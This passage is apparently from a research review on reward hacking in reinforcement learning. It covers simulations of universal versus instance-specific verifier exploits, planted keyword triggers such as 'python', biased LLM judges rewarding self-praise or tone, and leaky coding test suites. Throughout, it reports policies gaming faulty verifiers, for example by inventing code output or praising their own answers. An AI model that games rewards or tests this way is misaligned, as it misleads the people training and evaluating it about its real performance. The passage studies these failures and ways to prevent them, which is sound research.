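When each exploit worked on only one prompt, reinforcement learning cut the shared transformer's hack fraction from 0.128 to 0.025, with a standard error of 0.005 across seeds, and raised accuracy to 97.4 per cent. When one exploit worked on every prompt, the hack fraction ended at 0.160, with a standard error of 0.050, and accuracy reached only 84.0 per cent. Between these extremes, the hack fraction rose gradually, by an average of 0.0177 for each doubling of the block size. In a repeat of the sweep, the hack fraction for an exploit that worked on a quarter of the prompts still ended 0.081 below its starting value.

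Results for the universal exploit varied widely across the ten runs. Five ended with a hack fraction of 0.08 or less, four ended between 0.14 and 0.22, and one reached 0.56. The median is 0.11, slightly below the starting value, and the mean is higher in large part because of the run that reached 0.56. At this learning rate, training did not suppress the universal exploit on average, but the runs don't show that training reliably amplified it.

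The controls suggest that parameter sharing causes the difference. The table's hack fraction rose by about 0.16 at both ends of the sweep, and the rise changed by only 0.0028 with each doubling of the number of prompts the exploit works on. With separate copies of the transformer, the slope was 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. The shared transformer's slope under matched conditions was 0.0210. When prompts were assigned to blocks at random, the slope was still 0.0270 for the transformer, compared with −0.0001 for the table.

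Li and colleagues also used the copies to measure how sharing changes the odds of producing the exploit rather than the correct answer. Sharing lowered the log odds of an instance-specific exploit by 1.00 (95 per cent interval 0.36 to 1.56) and raised those of the universal exploit by 2.11 (95 per cent interval 0.75 to 3.85). This made the odds about 2.7 times lower for the instance-specific exploit and about eight times higher for the universal one.

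The learning rate mattered a great deal. The table below shows the change in hack fraction from the start of training, averaged over ten seeds, for every setting in which the transformer's training did not diverge.

| Training method | Learning rate | Transformer, instance-specific | Transformer, universal | Table, instance-specific | Table, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
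| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | +0.110 | +0.116 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | −0.042 | −0.041 |
| Plain gradient steps | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
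| Plain gradient steps | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 | −0.045 | −0.045 |

In every row, the transformer ends with more hacking when the exploit is universal than when the exploits are instance-specific. Whether hacking rises or falls overall depends on the step size. With Adam, the result for the universal exploit was ambiguous at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.003, training strongly amplified the universal exploit in all ten seeds but still suppressed the instance-specific exploits in every seed. At 0.01, it amplified the instance-specific exploits in all ten seeds too, and accuracy in that condition fell to 27.5 per cent. Under GRPO, which comes closest to how people train language models, the universal exploit became more common in every seed at the two larger learning rates.

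Some of the table's flat results come from policies that had barely begun to change. At the smaller learning rates the table learned much more slowly than the transformer, and in several settings it was earning only 50 to 65 per cent of the available reward after 400 steps. The separate copies are better evidence because they have the same architecture as the transformer and took the same number of steps. At full acceptance their average accuracy reached 95.9 per cent.

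The number of verifier errors mattered less than how many prompts shared them. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues let the verifier accept one to eight wrong strings per prompt, while holding the exploits' total starting probability at 3 per cent. They also varied the acceptance rate eightfold. The acceptance rate explained 43 per cent of the variance in the odds of hacking, and the false-positive rate explained 12 per cent.

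Simulations with pools of 16 and 64 prompts gave roughly the same results when the exploit worked on the same fraction of prompts, but different results when it worked on the same number. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a universal exploit's advantage over an exploit on an isolated prompt grows with the size of the pool. In the simulations, the training objective averages over all prompts, so in a larger pool each prompt's own push shrinks while the shared push stays about the same.

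### Does the universal exploit rise sooner?

These figures describe where runs end, whereas the claim concerns how early an exploit takes off. Two other measurements bear on speed.

Li and colleagues calculated how strongly updates on other prompts would raise an exploit's log-probability at the very start of training. The effect was 12.2 for the universal exploit and 6.6 for the instance-specific ones, in the same arbitrary units, so it was less than twice as large for the universal exploit. Other prompts helped even the instance-specific exploits at first, perhaps because part of the effect raises the log-probabilities of the exploit and the correct answer equally.

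In the runs with plain gradient steps, the policy earned reward 99.4 per cent of the time after 40 steps if the exploit was universal and 84.8 per cent if the exploits were instance-specific. Nearly all rewarded outputs were wrong by the end of the universal runs, so their faster rise in reward was probably largely a faster rise in hacking. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning picks up universal exploits first, although Li and colleagues did not report when hacking began for each kind of exploit.

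### Comparison with the predicted threshold

In this task, the change in hack fraction crossed zero at an acceptance rate of about 0.27 under GRPO and about 0.07 with plain gradient steps. Both values are below the policy's starting overall pass rate of 0.475, which would be the crossing point if the threshold from the growth equations applied directly.

The main reason is that the derivation assumed the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. Here it is more likely on the prompts that accept it, because Li and colleagues had demonstrated it only on those. An instance-specific exploit starts with a probability of 3.3 per cent on its own prompt and about 0.5 per cent on each of the other 63, so its own prompt accounts for 9 per cent of the exploit's total probability. When an exploit works on a block of 16 prompts, a quarter of the total, those prompts account for 68 per cent. The policy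 seldom produces the exploit on prompts where the verifier would reject it, so rejections do little to suppress it.

The share of the exploit's probability that falls on prompts where it works is therefore the quantity to compare with the pass rate. Li and colleagues also weight each prompt by how similar its gradient is to the gradient of the prompt in question, and call the result effective universality.

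To test this explanation, they trained a starting model to give the same wrong string on all prompts with nearly equal probability, and changed only which prompts accept it. When the string didn't start out more likely on the prompts that accept it, training suppressed it at every acceptance rate below 1. Even when half the prompts accepted it, the transformer's hack fraction ended 0.069 lower than the table's. The pass rate climbs towards 1 as the policy learns, so the threshold eventually exceeds the acceptance rate of any exploit that some prompts reject. When all prompts accepted the string, its average change was within the error bar at the selected learning rate, but the hack fraction rose by 0.439 at the next higher rate.

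Li and colleagues also checked the prediction against the exact gradient during training. Averaged over prompts, the weighted threshold gave the right direction at 93 per cent of 28 checkpoints. For individual prompts it was right 70 per cent of the time, while the simpler formula with the raw acceptance rate was right only 53 per cent of the time. The threshold leaves out a part of the update that was about as large as the part it describes. The threshold is a reasonable guide to which way sharing pushes an exploit on average, but it can't predict where a run will end.

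These experiments also give a value for κ, the similarity between gradients on different prompts. It averaged 0.29 for the universal exploit, 0.03 for correct answers and 0.02 for instance-specific exploits. With 64 prompts, the earlier formula then gives the universal exploit a growth factor of about 19, far more than its measured head start in the push from other prompts, which was less than two. The formula counts only the effect of a string on the same string in other prompts.

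### Which errors to fix first

Li and colleagues compared two ways to repair half of a verifier's errors. They planted both kinds of exploit in one starting model, with a universal string and an instance-specific string on every prompt. One repair stops the verifier accepting the universal string, and the other stops it accepting any of the 64 instance-specific strings. Each removes 64 wrong verdicts.

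At the selected learning rate, the policy reached 98.7 per cent accuracy after the universal repair and 90.9 per cent after the other repair, a gap of 8 points with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 13. At the next higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points, with an interval of 22 to 55. Reward stayed at 97.3 per cent or higher in all these conditions, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

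Sharing explains only part of the gap. The table also did 6 points better after the universal repair, because the starting model gave the two kinds of exploit unequal probabilities. If the two effects add up, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the larger learning rate but only 2 of the 8 at the selected one, and the interval for those 2 points includes zero. The results on this task therefore strongly support fixing universal errors first only when training is aggressive enough to amplify them.

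To prevent hacking, trainers sometimes penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. In simulations where each exploit worked on a single prompt, a strong penalty completely cancelled training's suppression of hacking, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty preserves the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers, so it also preserves hacking that training would otherwise have removed.

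### What carries over to language models

In the simulation, Li and colleagues could give each prompt its own weights, hold the false-positive rate exactly constant and calculate true accuracy without sampling. This control let them show that cross-prompt transfer can produce the difference between universal and instance-specific exploits, but not how large the difference is in a model with billions of weights, where gradients on different prompts may be more similar or less similar than in the simulation.

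The task also leaves out the search for exploits. Each exploit starts with a probability of about 3 per cent, so a GRPO step with 512 outputs contains about 17 rewarded exploits on average, whereas a language model may need thousands of outputs to produce one. All 64 prompts appear in every step, so the simulation does not test what happens when a prompt returns only once every 70 steps.

Its exploits are also unusually simple, since an answer has only two tokens. The instance-specific strings are random, so they have almost no gradient similarity. Wrong programs that pass leaky test suites may have more in common, which would narrow the gap between the two kinds of exploit.

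Li and colleagues have not tested their hypothesis that universality explains why earlier studies of language models disagree, and one of those studies fits it only loosely. Zhang found that false positives on individual coding tasks did not grow, but from the simulation one would expect them to shrink. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring effective universality on a real model and verifier, which Li and colleagues say can be done using the gradients on individual prompts.

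No other published study appears to vary the share of prompts on which an exploit works while holding the rest fixed. The survey by Gupta and Joshi compares the training outcomes of 16 studies, none of which varies this share. Egashira and colleagues studied a related question by varying how reliably a planted trigger earns reward.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest comparison in a language model. The paper trains Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can replace the test with one that always passes. When every prompt allowed this, ordinary training led to hacking on most outputs, and in two of three runs the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly collapsed. In another version, half the prompts said the test file was read-only,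 and on those the verifier ignored any changes to it. Honest performance then held up about as well under ordinary training as under the methods designed to prevent hacking. But the model could tell from the instruction which prompts allowed the exploit, so it could hack on those and keep learning from the rest.

Ward and colleagues got a different result when they removed such a cue. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller language model, to sort lists of numbers, again with a hack that works on half the prompts. When only a subtle feature of the list marked those prompts, the model tried the hack on all of them and never learned to sort. This fits the prediction that, if the honest pass rate is low, an exploit with an acceptance rate of one half can spread to prompts where it earns nothing. Neither experiment measures how quickly the exploit rises at different acceptance rates.

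*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) fitted a simulator to real training runs on coding tasks. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and it lets outcomes on one prompt change these probabilities on others. After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, it predicted when hacking would reach half of all outputs in a model with 4 billion weights, with a typical error of 11.3 per cent across eight new training set-ups. The set-ups differed in such things as learning rate and prompt order, so the result does not show how the onset of hacking changes with the share of prompts that accept an exploit. It also does not show how much of the simulator's accuracy depends on including influence between prompts.

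## Language-model experiments with deliberately planted verifier errors

Li and colleagues isolated cross-prompt transfer by giving each prompt its own copy of a tiny network. That is impractical for a language model with billions of weights, but experimenters can still control the verifier. They usually choose a task that a program can grade correctly, corrupt the training verdicts according to a rule, and keep the correct verdicts to track true reward. The rule determines which wrong outputs are rewarded and whether the same behaviour is rewarded on other problems.

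### Random flips

The simplest way to plant errors is to flip the verifier's verdicts at random. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped them for whole maths questions, so that on an affected question every wrong answer earned reward and the right answer earned none. Gupta and Joshi report the results. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on 500 test problems, compared with 75.85 per cent without flips. It learned nothing at 50 per cent, where a verdict carries no information. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent.

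Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment on the Python tasks of MBPP, where the reward is the share of three tests that a program passes. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they inverted every test result for the whole group of outputs. With correct verdicts, Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 late in training. Flipping up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and flipping 30 per cent lowered it by about two. The score fell sharply from 40 per cent. The uncertainty is wider than the losses at the lower rates (at 20 per cent, the interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better), so the result is better read as small losses than as no loss.

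Flipping single outputs does more damage than flipping whole groups, even at the same rate:

| Verdicts, with a flip rate of 10 per cent | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole groups flipped | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Single outputs flipped | 0.864 | 0.866 |

Both kinds of flip have the same false-positive and false-negative rates, and so the same Youden's index, 0.8. Their effects differ because GRPO compares responses within a group. A whole-group flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 80 per cent of it at a flip rate of 10 per cent. On average, the updates are weaker but still point in the right direction.

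When all eight outputs for a problem fail every test, flipping the whole group gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group does not change the policy. If the trainer instead flips outputs individually, 57 per cent of such groups (1 − 0.9⁸) contain at least one wrong output with a reward. Often there is exactly one, and its advantage of 2.47 pushes the policy hard towards an arbitrary wrong program. This probably explains part of the gap, although Plesner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons with only one or two seeds and do not claim to have proved the cause.

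Random verifier errors reward different wrong programs from one step to the next, so they mostly slow learning. In a run of fixed length, slower learning can also mean a worse result. Gupta and Joshi record losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending on the model. They used a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and no clipping.

Results differed when Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with an LLM judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871. They did only one run with each judge and did not identify an exploit, but an exploit would also make the training score rise while the true score fell.

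### A keyword that pays on every problem

Egashira and colleagues planted exploits in a task of adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade exactly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a close relative of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four outputs per problem. They tuned the difficulty so that both models began with about 20 per cent of their answers right and reached about 90 per cent when trained with a correct verifier.

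In the main experiment, the verifier grades correctly except that it rewards any output containing a certain keyword, whatever the answer. The keyword is therefore a universal exploit with an acceptance rate of 1. Other versions accept wrong answers that are numerically close to the right one, accept or reject at random, or reject correct answers in a particular format. The table gives each trained model's pass@1, the percentage of its outputs with the right answer, on 500 new problems.

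| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
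| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and false negatives did little lasting harm. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives, sometimes in odd ways. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen and OLMo both still learned the arithmetic. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

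The two keywords gave very different results. With "Certainly", the policy learned to begin its answers with the word and then solve the problem more or less normally. Soon nearly every output earned reward and learning stalled, so the final accuracy roughly reflects how far honest solving had progressed before the exploit took over. The policy kept much of its ability. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 90.0 per cent of the problems at least once, close to the 91.0 per cent after training with a correct verifier.

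Reinforcing the word "python" also reinforced the whole way of answering that usually came with it. The policy wrote a block of Python code, invented an output for it (nothing ran the code) and gave that number as its answer. On the example above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. This training reduced the share of problems the Qwen model could solve within 16 attempts from 86.2 per cent to 4.0 per cent.

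The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but not with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the run, so its learning curve resembled one from training with a correct verifier. The keyword would have earned a reward on every problem, but the model was too unlikely to write it for the reward to have any effect.

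### Why one keyword stalls training and another destroys it

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take outputs from the starting model, grade them with the correct verifier, compute each output's advantage within its group, and average these advantages over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the outputs yᵢ in Sₜ

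Here Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage under the correct verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs to each of two problems. On the first problem two are right, so each right output has an advantage of 0.87 and each wrong one −0.87. On the second problem only one is right, so it has an advantage of 1.50 and each wrong one −0.50. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong answer to the first problem, and in the right answer to the second, its conditional advantage is the average over those four outputs, (0.87 + 0.87 − 0.87 + 1.50)/4, or about 0.59. A phrase that appears in one wrong answer to the first problem and two wrong answers to the second has a conditional advantage of (−0.87 − 0.50 − 0.50)/3, or about −0.62. Real phrases have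 conditional advantages much closer to zero.

They then tested whether this number predicts the outcome, using three-token phrases (trigrams) as triggers. They listed the trigrams that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of 10,240 outputs from the starting model and removed those with non-alphabetic tokens, leaving 149. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of the 30 trigrams with a positive conditional advantage and for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The models were set to run for 300 steps, but 18 runs hit a four-hour time limit first, partly because some collapsing policies wrote very long outputs.

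Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the instructions and gave no answer |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase at each addition and solved the problem |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solved the problem without the phrase |
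| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in correct solutions |

Common phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse. Phrases that went with right answers caused a plateau, even the rarer ones with a positive conditional advantage, because learning to solve the problems also made those phrases more common. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded away.

The contrast between "reason step by" and "let me verify" is the most relevant to speed. The verifier rewarded both phrases on every problem, and their conditional advantages were nearly equal. "Reason step by" started out about twice as common and took over the policy, while "let me verify" vanished. Both phrases initially earn more than an average output, so under the growth equations both should become more common at first. But accuracy is rising at the same time, and "let me verify" was probably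 caught in the self-trapping that Mei and Osband describe, because honest solving became dominant before the phrase had spread.

A frequency of 5 per cent is also not very rare, since at 256 outputs per step the policy writes such a phrase about 13 times per step. The trigram experiment therefore covers competition between behaviours the policy already shows, but not the long search for an exploit that the policy produces once in ten thousand outputs.

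### A keyword that pays only some of the time

In a further experiment, the verifier gave the keyword its undeserved reward only some of the time. When "python" was rewarded 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower than with a correct verifier but no longer ended in total collapse. Qwen started to collapse, recovered after about step 100 and ended below the level it reached with a correct verifier. At 50 per cent, neither model exploited the keyword, and the learning curves were close to those with a correct verifier.

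Gupta and Joshi explain the 50 per cent result by a conditional advantage that is too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the correct verifier's verdicts, so it is the same whether the keyword is rewarded always or half the time. Average reward is a simpler explanation. An answer with invented Python output is almost always wrong, so it gets an average reward of about 0.5 when the keyword is rewarded half the time and about 0.8 when it is rewarded 80 per cent of the time. Honest solving can do better than both, reaching 0.86 for Qwen and 0.94 for OLMo. At 80 per cent, however, the keyword gets far more reward than honest attempts do early in training, and only slightly less than a fully trained honest policy does. A policy would therefore be slow to abandon the keyword, as Qwen was.

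This is close to the sharing threshold from the mathematics, where an exploit spreads only if its acceptance rate exceeds the pass rate of everything else the policy writes. Here, though, the keyword was rewarded at random. No feature of a problem showed whether the keyword would work, so the policy could not learn to use it selectively.

### A narrower error that did more harm

The verifier that accepts nearby answers also has a systematic error, but the policy can exploit it while still attempting the task. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, and learning stalled. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, Qwen's final accuracy was 69.2 per cent.

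Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's guesses fall anywhere within 5 of some central value. If the verifier uses the original rule and accepts 90 to 110, guesses centred on 100 always earn reward, so the reward never pushes the policy away from the right answer. If the verifier accepts only the upper half of that range, 100 to 110, guesses centred on 100 earn reward about half the time, while guesses centred on 105 always earn it. The reward then favours overestimating, and it favours the same bias on every problem.

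The false-positive rate at the start of training gave the wrong ranking here and was also a weak predictor in Li and colleagues' multiplication task.

### Occasional checks by a correct verifier

If a correct verifier exists but takes too many resources to run on every step, a trainer could run it on only some steps. With exploits that cause a plateau, using it on one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. With "python", using it on one step in ten only delayed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

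In most cases the policy kept using the exploit. It learned to include the trigger and also solve the problem, so the faulty verifier rewarded all of its outputs and the policy learned nothing from those steps. It learned arithmetic from the steps that used the correct verifier. A trainer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the faulty verifier was now harmless, although the policy was still triggering its error on nearly every output.

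### Biases planted in a judge

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice don't have one right answer as arithmetic does, so trainers often use an LLM judge that scores each output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment for planting errors in such judges.

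Wang and colleagues used two copies of the same judge model, Qwen3.5-27B. One scored the output normally. The other checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the sum, and the normal score served as the reference for true quality. The four features were certain words, a polite or reassuring tone, praise of the model's own answer, and a fixed layout. They planted each feature in two datasets, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (following instructions), for eight runs in total.

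The onset of hacking is defined as the first step where the gap between the biased and normal scores passes a threshold and the feature is common enough among the top-scoring outputs. The onset used is the most frequent result across 12 combinations of thresholds.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
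| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | never |
| HealthBench | Layout | – | never |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with real success on the task. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good output divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, over the first 60 steps. If 20 of 100 good outputs contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 32 of 100 poor ones do (odds of 0.47), the ratio is 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good outputs, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor ones.

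Within each dataset, features with higher ratios rose earlier. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when a feature often appears in good answers, reinforcing those answers also makes the feature more likely. The policy then writes the feature more often, so the bonus has more chances to reinforce it.

The evidence for this explanation is more limited than the table suggests, because it comes from six onsets with one small policy. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because they were rare. They also repeated two of the runs with different bonuses. At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout feature on VerInstruct rose about 190 steps later than the word feature on HealthBench, even though its odds ratio was higher. The difference in datasets may account for this, but the odds ratio alone does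 not predict the order.

Qwen3-4B may have been slow to pick up the layout feature partly because it was hard to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the required layout in 66 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 95 per cent for each of the other features. The layout also spread more slowly once hacking had begun. Its share of outputs took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the size of the bonus. Bonus size did affect when hacking began. For the word feature on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

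Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. It scored 43.2 and 44.4 with the other two exploited features. A feature associated with poor answers may be slow to spread but harmful once it does, which fits the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments. The trigrams that faded might have returned with longer training, since those runs stopped at 300 steps and both self-praise biases in CHERRL began to spread rapidly after step 450.

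### Universal exploits against random noise

Every planted exploit in these experiments is rewarded regardless of the problem, but onset in CHERRL varies by a factor of seven, and two of the eight biases never took hold. Universal reward alone therefore does not ensure that a model learns an exploit quickly. Timing also depends on the exploit's starting probability, its link with correct answers and how difficult the behaviour is to produce.

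The experiments show that the consistency of undeserved reward matters more than its amount. The starting OLMo model gets about 84 per cent of its answers wrong, so a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random gives undeserved reward to about 42 per cent of outputs. A verifier that rewards the phrase "reason step by" can give undeserved reward to at most 12.8 per cent of outputs, the share that contain the phrase. Yet the model trained with the random verifier reached 87.4 per cent accuracy, while the one trained with the phrase fell to 2 per cent.

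Random noise does not model instance-specific exploits well because its errors do not persist. Egashira and colleagues trained on each of 32,000 problems in only one step, so a wrong answer that was rewarded on a single problem could not be rewarded again in a later step. Plesner and colleagues reused the same 374 coding problems but drew new random flips each time, and they say that their experiments do not model lasting blind spots in a verifier. A direct comparison would need a verifier that accepts the same wrong answer to a given problem every time the policy returns to it.

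## Test suites whose errors differ from task to task

A planted keyword is rewarded on every prompt, but each gap in a test suite affects only one task. Zhang trained policies on tests with such gaps in an experiment that changed only the tests.

### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings and the same five random seeds. Each arm ran for 400 steps. In the leaky arm, a program earned reward by passing the task's three or so original tests. In the hardened arm, it had to pass the hundred or so extra tests from the extended version, MBPP+, instead. The two sets have no test in common on 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing any results.

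The leaky arm earned far more reward. Of the programs it wrote, 49.97 per cent passed both sets of tests and another 8.82 per cent passed only the originals. The hardened arm passed its own tests 50.42 per cent of the time, so the leaky arm's training reward was 8.37 points higher. (Zhang also describes the 8.82 per cent as a share of rewarded programs, but the totals fit only a share of all programs. As a share of rewarded programs it is about 15 per cent.)

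On 292 tasks that neither arm had trained on, the difference almost disappeared. The hardened arm scored 0.20 points higher on the extra tests, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as harmless. That margin is generous, because both arms improved on the starting model by only about two points on these tasks. The interval rules out a leak that removed half of the improvement, but not one that removed a third.

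### Rewarded errors that did not spread

The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow either. It was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within the noise. When Zhang repeated the experiment, the share fell slightly with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and stayed flat with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Because 400 steps might be too few, Zhang then ran those two models for 800 steps, with three new seeds per arm. The preregistered test for growth relied mainly on groups in which every rewarded program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. These groups made up 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with any reward in the 400-step runs. Over 800 steps, their share fell by about 0.01 points per 100 steps in both models.

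The DeepSeek runs were sensitive enough to detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were not, and would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run roughly 63 per cent of the time. The share of correct programs rose by 0.75 points per 100 steps in the DeepSeek runs and by 1.26 in the Llama runs.

Zhang concludes that the weak tests select errors the model already makes. To check this, Zhang sampled programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks that leaked reward persistently. Among the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after on nine of the tasks. Pooling the samples differently reduces that count to seven.

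The way GRPO assigns advantages helps to explain the lack of growth. If a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage, so the update does not favour either. Only groups without a correct solution favour the wrong programs. Such groups are common on the worst tasks, where every passing program in Zhang's pre-training audit was wrong. Among the groups on these tasks in which some programs earned reward and others did not, only 14.9 per cent contained a correct solution. The update therefore pushed the policy towards wrong code on these tasks, but this produced no measurable growth across the run.

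### What the flat share can and cannot show

The result is what the claim predicts for instance-specific exploits, but several features of the experiment could produce a flat line by themselves.

Some of the supposed exploits were not errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs against written rules and confirmed only 47.6 per cent as wrong programs, with an interval from 36 to 61 per cent. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. On one task, about the longest run of capital letters in a string, 48 of the 102 extra tests require a wrong answer because a buggy reference solution generated them. Confirmed errors therefore made up only about 7 per cent of rewarded programs. Zhang found no growth in this smaller set either.

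Each task also came up rarely. Judging from the totals, the policy wrote 16 programs per step, eight for each of two tasks, so each task came up about three times in 400 steps and six times in 800. The policy therefore had few chances to learn a wrong program that works on only one task. Correct solving improved under the same schedule, presumably because practice on one task helps with the next. A correct method earns reward on nearly every task, as a universal exploit does. This difference between correct solving and task-specific wrong programs is the best evidence in Zhang's data for the claim.

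About half of the false positives came from 18 tasks. In an average run, the policy would have written about 26 programs for each of these tasks, and about 16 of them would have been false positives. The policy already got these tasks wrong more often than not when training began, so it had nothing to discover and little room to increase the share of wrong programs. An experiment like this can't measure when exploitation begins, so it doesn't show how long a policy would take to find a rare exploit that works on a single task.

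The reward also did not concentrate on one program. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The policy kept making a similar mistake in new ways, which suggests an ordinary misunderstanding of the task more than a memorized answer.

Finally, Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to short tasks. Test quality seems to matter more for larger models and harder problems. *CodeContests+* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competitive programming and reports consistent gains from better tests, especially on easy and medium problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) also reports large gains from tests that catch subtle bugs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) attributes better generalization to roughly 200 more varied tests per problem. These results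 conflict with Zhang's near-zero difference but not with the flat share of false positives, because better tests can improve a policy by giving it a more accurate signal on each problem, whether or not any particular wrong program was spreading.

Zhang's experiment gives no consistent evidence that leaky tests teach a policy a general habit of writing programs that do just enough to pass. Such a habit should do the most harm on new tasks whose original tests are also weak. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with weak original tests, the hardened Qwen models finished 1.60 points ahead, compared with no difference on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60 per cent of that gap, and Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data. With the DeepSeek model, the leaky arm finished 1.39 points ahead on such tasks instead.

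### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

Weak tests accept wrong programs as well as correct ones, but a wrong answer key is a harsher error because it rewards one wrong answer and rejects the right one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested keys made from wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written. They started with an existing dataset and removed the 16.4 per cent of supposedly wrong answers that turned out to be correct or could not be shown to be wrong. For each of the remaining 12,769 problems, the key always rewards the same mistake, one that the model is likely to make.

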